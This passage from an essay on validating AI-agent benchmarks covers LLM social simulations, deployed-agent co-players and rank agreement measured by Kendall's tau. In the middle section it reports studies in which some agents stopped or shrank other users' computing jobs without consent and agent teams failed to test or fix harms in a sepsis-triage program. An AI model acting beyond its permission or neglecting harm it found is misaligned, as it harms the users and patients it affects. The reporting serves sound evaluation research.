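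Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, think the problems are tractable. They cite a test on 70 experiments with representative US samples, in which GPT-4 predicted how much each treatment would change people's average response. After adjustment for measurement error, its predictions correlated at 0.91 with the real effects. That corresponds to about 83 per cent of the variation, not the 91 per cent that Anthis and colleagues report. Ordinary people's forecasts reached a correlation of 0.84, so many of the effects were fairly easy to guess. In another study, models given long interviews with 1,052 people predicted their survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

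Anthis and colleagues identify five problems: too little variety, bias, a tendency to please the user, humanlike answers that come from unhumanlike processes, and failure in unfamiliar situations. They propose remedies such as giving models richer personal histories and training them on data from experiments. For now, they recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploring ideas. They also want researchers to register predictions before collecting human data, so that a model cannot succeed by repeating published results from its training data.

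One example shows why a lack of variety matters to a benchmark. In a game where each player asks for between 11 and 20 points, a player who asks for exactly one less than the opponent gets a 20-point bonus. Language models nearly always asked for 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. A candidate that always asked for 18 would collect the bonus from every model that asked for 19, but much less often from people.

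The two sides agree that simulations need tests against new human data, but differ over how likely those tests are to succeed. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) take an intermediate position that depends on how the simulation is used. They accept language-model agents in educational games, and in exploratory work if the patterns persist when the seed, wording and model change. For explaining causes, they would allow such agents only inside a larger model with explicit rules. They consider precise forecasts unsupported. Their classification does not cover ranking AI agents.

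The best evidence that Anthis and colleagues offer, GPT-4's forecasts of survey experiment results, is relevant to ranking agents. A treatment effect is a difference between two conditions, just as a lead is a difference between two agents, so an error shared by both sides cancels out. But GPT-4 was not playing people who had to respond to one another, and the commuters went wrong when they interacted.

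Larooij and Törnberg's point about purpose applies more directly. A benchmark only has to rank agents correctly, so some of the criticism doesn't apply to it. But its designers have to show that the ranking holds outside the benchmark, and they cannot show this by having a panel judge Fruitville's merchants believable.

### Co-players as samples of deployed agents

The dispute about imitating people probably matters less when a benchmark is meant to predict dealings with other AI agents. If shops deploy purchasing agents that run on Claude, a co-player that runs on Claude is a sample of the same kind of agent. This is a strong argument for model-run co-players, and it explains why a benchmark can be more convincing about markets of agents than about markets of people. But a deployed agent also has tools and instructions from its owner, its mistakes have real consequences, and it meets agents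 that run on other models.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested several of these differences. In 77 scenarios, users with different goals shared a resource such as a clinic's calendar. Either each user had a separate agent, or a single coordinator agent served everyone. Separate agents did worse in all four types of setting. When researchers shared an overnight computing budget, teams of separate Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64 per cent.

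How agents treated other users depended on the model. In the computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. A candidate tested only among Opus 5 agents would not need to defend its user's jobs, so its score would not show whether it could.

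Instructions mattered even more in the clinic, where each agent had to book an urgent patient and rebook anyone who lost a slot. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to put urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on information from other callers and to finish the booking before ending a call. Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent for teams of Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent for teams of Sonnet 5. Sonnet with these instructions easily beat Opus without them, so a ranking of the two models under one prompt is a poor guide to deployments where each owner writes a different prompt.

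The effect of a tool can also reverse between settings. In the computing scenarios, Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best result when they could message one another and 7 per cent when they could not. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, they scored 69.5 per cent with messages and 81.0 per cent without them.

Agents can behave differently in a team than alone, even when they share the same model and goal. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), Claude models wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The models had to choose between catching nearly every case and keeping costs down. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of nine agents wrote the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 36 points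 for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Results from a single agent therefore did not predict how a team would behave, and the gap on one task did not predict the gap on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program or to fix the harm they found, and these differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The explanation fits the recommender less well. Putting one agent in charge of safety and writing down the safety requirements was the most reliable remedy. All the teams shared a goal and ran on one company's models, so the size of these gaps may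 not carry over to markets where agents compete.

Co-players in a benchmark may also receive more similar inputs than deployed agents do. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services with limited capacity. In some groups, all nine agents saw the same random number, while in others each agent saw its own. The agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both cases, but giving them different numbers spread the agents in a group across the two services and reduced waste. Deployed agents read different emails and serve different people, so a benchmark that gives every co-player the same prompt may exaggerate how often they all make the same choice.

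The difference in stakes is the hardest to test. An owner who can lose real money may limit what an agent can spend or step in when a deal looks bad, but nobody has a reason to do either to protect Fruitville's coins.

Records of deployed agents can show which of these differences matter, but the available records are crude. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) analysed three weeks of activity by 90,704 agents on MoltBook, a discussion site where only AI agents can post. About 93.5 per cent of the agents were peripheral and barely active, unlike the players in a benchmark where everyone takes a turn in every round.

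Yee and Koh found only 164 cases of sustained collaboration among 60,045 technical discussions. These threads scored clearly lower than comparable single-agent threads on their measure of quality, which rewards working code and tests. Yee and Koh acknowledge that the collaborative threads may have involved harder problems. The archive also does not record which model each agent used, so nobody can use it to check a ranking of models.

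### Testing whether a ranking survives

The direct test is to run the same agents in the simulation and in the real setting, then compare the two orders. *Kendall's τ* measures how well they agree. If $C$ pairs of agents are in the same order in both settings, $D$ pairs are in opposite orders and there are $n$ agents, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A $\tau$ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means they are reversed, and random rankings average 0. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

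The clinic is an example, although both of its settings are simulated. In one version, each urgent patient gave all the facts in a single call. In the other, the facts came out over several calls, as they often would in practice.

| Team of agents | Success, one call | Success, several calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.8% |
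| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1% | 70.2% |

Three of the ten pairs keep their order, so $\tau = (3-7)/10 = -0.4$. Opus 5 moves from last place to first because its score hardly changes while the others fall by 15 to 45 points. If every team had lost 30 points, the ranking would have stayed the same even though the scores would have been just as misleading. The table doesn't compare the models fairly, because their reasoning settings varied, but it shows that a tidy scenario can rank the wrong agent first.

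A high τ can also mislead, because systems that are far apart in quality are easy to order. *AutoSim* (2026) used simulated users to rank 12 conversational search systems and compared the result with a ranking from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Overall τ was 0.66, meaning the two rankings agreed on the order of about five pairs in six. Among the six systems closest in quality, τ was 0.33 on data from 2023 and 0.87 on data from 2024. Leading agents are usually close in quality, so the overall τ may not indicate how reliably a simulation can order them.

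When a simulation ranks only a few agents, it can match the human ranking exactly by chance. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared four versions of a chatbot. When simulated users held their own conversations with the chatbots, they ranked them in the same order as people did, which a random ranking would do one time in 24. When the simulated users only supplied judgements, without holding the conversations, they swapped the top two versions, which people had separated by a slim margin.

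*Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) found that users played by a language model generally ranked systems correctly when the systems shared an underlying design, but had trouble ranking a more varied set. So a simulation that correctly ranks five versions of one agent scaffold may still misrank five unrelated ones.

Human rankings are noisy too. Splitting the human trials in half and calculating τ between the halves shows how much agreement to expect. If τ between two groups of shoppers is only 0.6, a simulation that also reaches 0.6 against the human rankings matches them about as well as can be expected.

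When agent rankings from real and simulated users agree, the agreement should not come from a scorer they share. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compared two such rankings using Kendall's τ, but both depended on the same judge model to label users' reactions. If that judge favours one agent's style, it will favour it in both rankings. Scores calculated from a ledger avoid this problem because they don't depend on a judge model.

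Trials with people need careful design because people differ so much in skill. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) observes that researchers seldom check cross-play rankings against human partners and describes a planned study to do so. One hundred participants will each play a game alone and with all four types of agent, so that the analysis can compare each person's results across agents. In Fruitville, each shopper would likewise haggle with every candidate, in random order so that no candidate always met shoppers who had already practised.

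A small human trial can also correct a large simulation. *Personality engineering with AI agents* describes a method called *prediction-powered inference*, which combines human data with a model's predictions without treating the two as interchangeable. A simple version for a benchmark is

$$\hat{h}_i = \bar{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(h_{ik} - s_{ik})$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is agent $i$'s average over many simulated scenarios, and $h_{ik}$ and $s_{ik}$ are its scores with people and with simulated buyers in each of $n$ scenarios run both ways. Suppose agent A earns 2.0 coins in the simulation and B earns 1.9. If people pay A 0.4 coins less than simulated buyers do, and B only 0.1 less, the corrected scores are 1.6 and 1.8, and B is ahead. The method improves precision only if scenarios that go well in simulation also tend to go well with people. Otherwise, the average from the human trials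 alone is a better estimate.

For deployed agents, the designer can check the results by randomly assigning real dealings to the candidates, starting with small sums. Comparing the records of agents that users chose themselves gives much weaker evidence, because careful users may choose different agents from careless ones, or give them easier work. The log should include the other side's model and tools wherever possible, so that the designer can see which kinds of counterpart the simulation left out.
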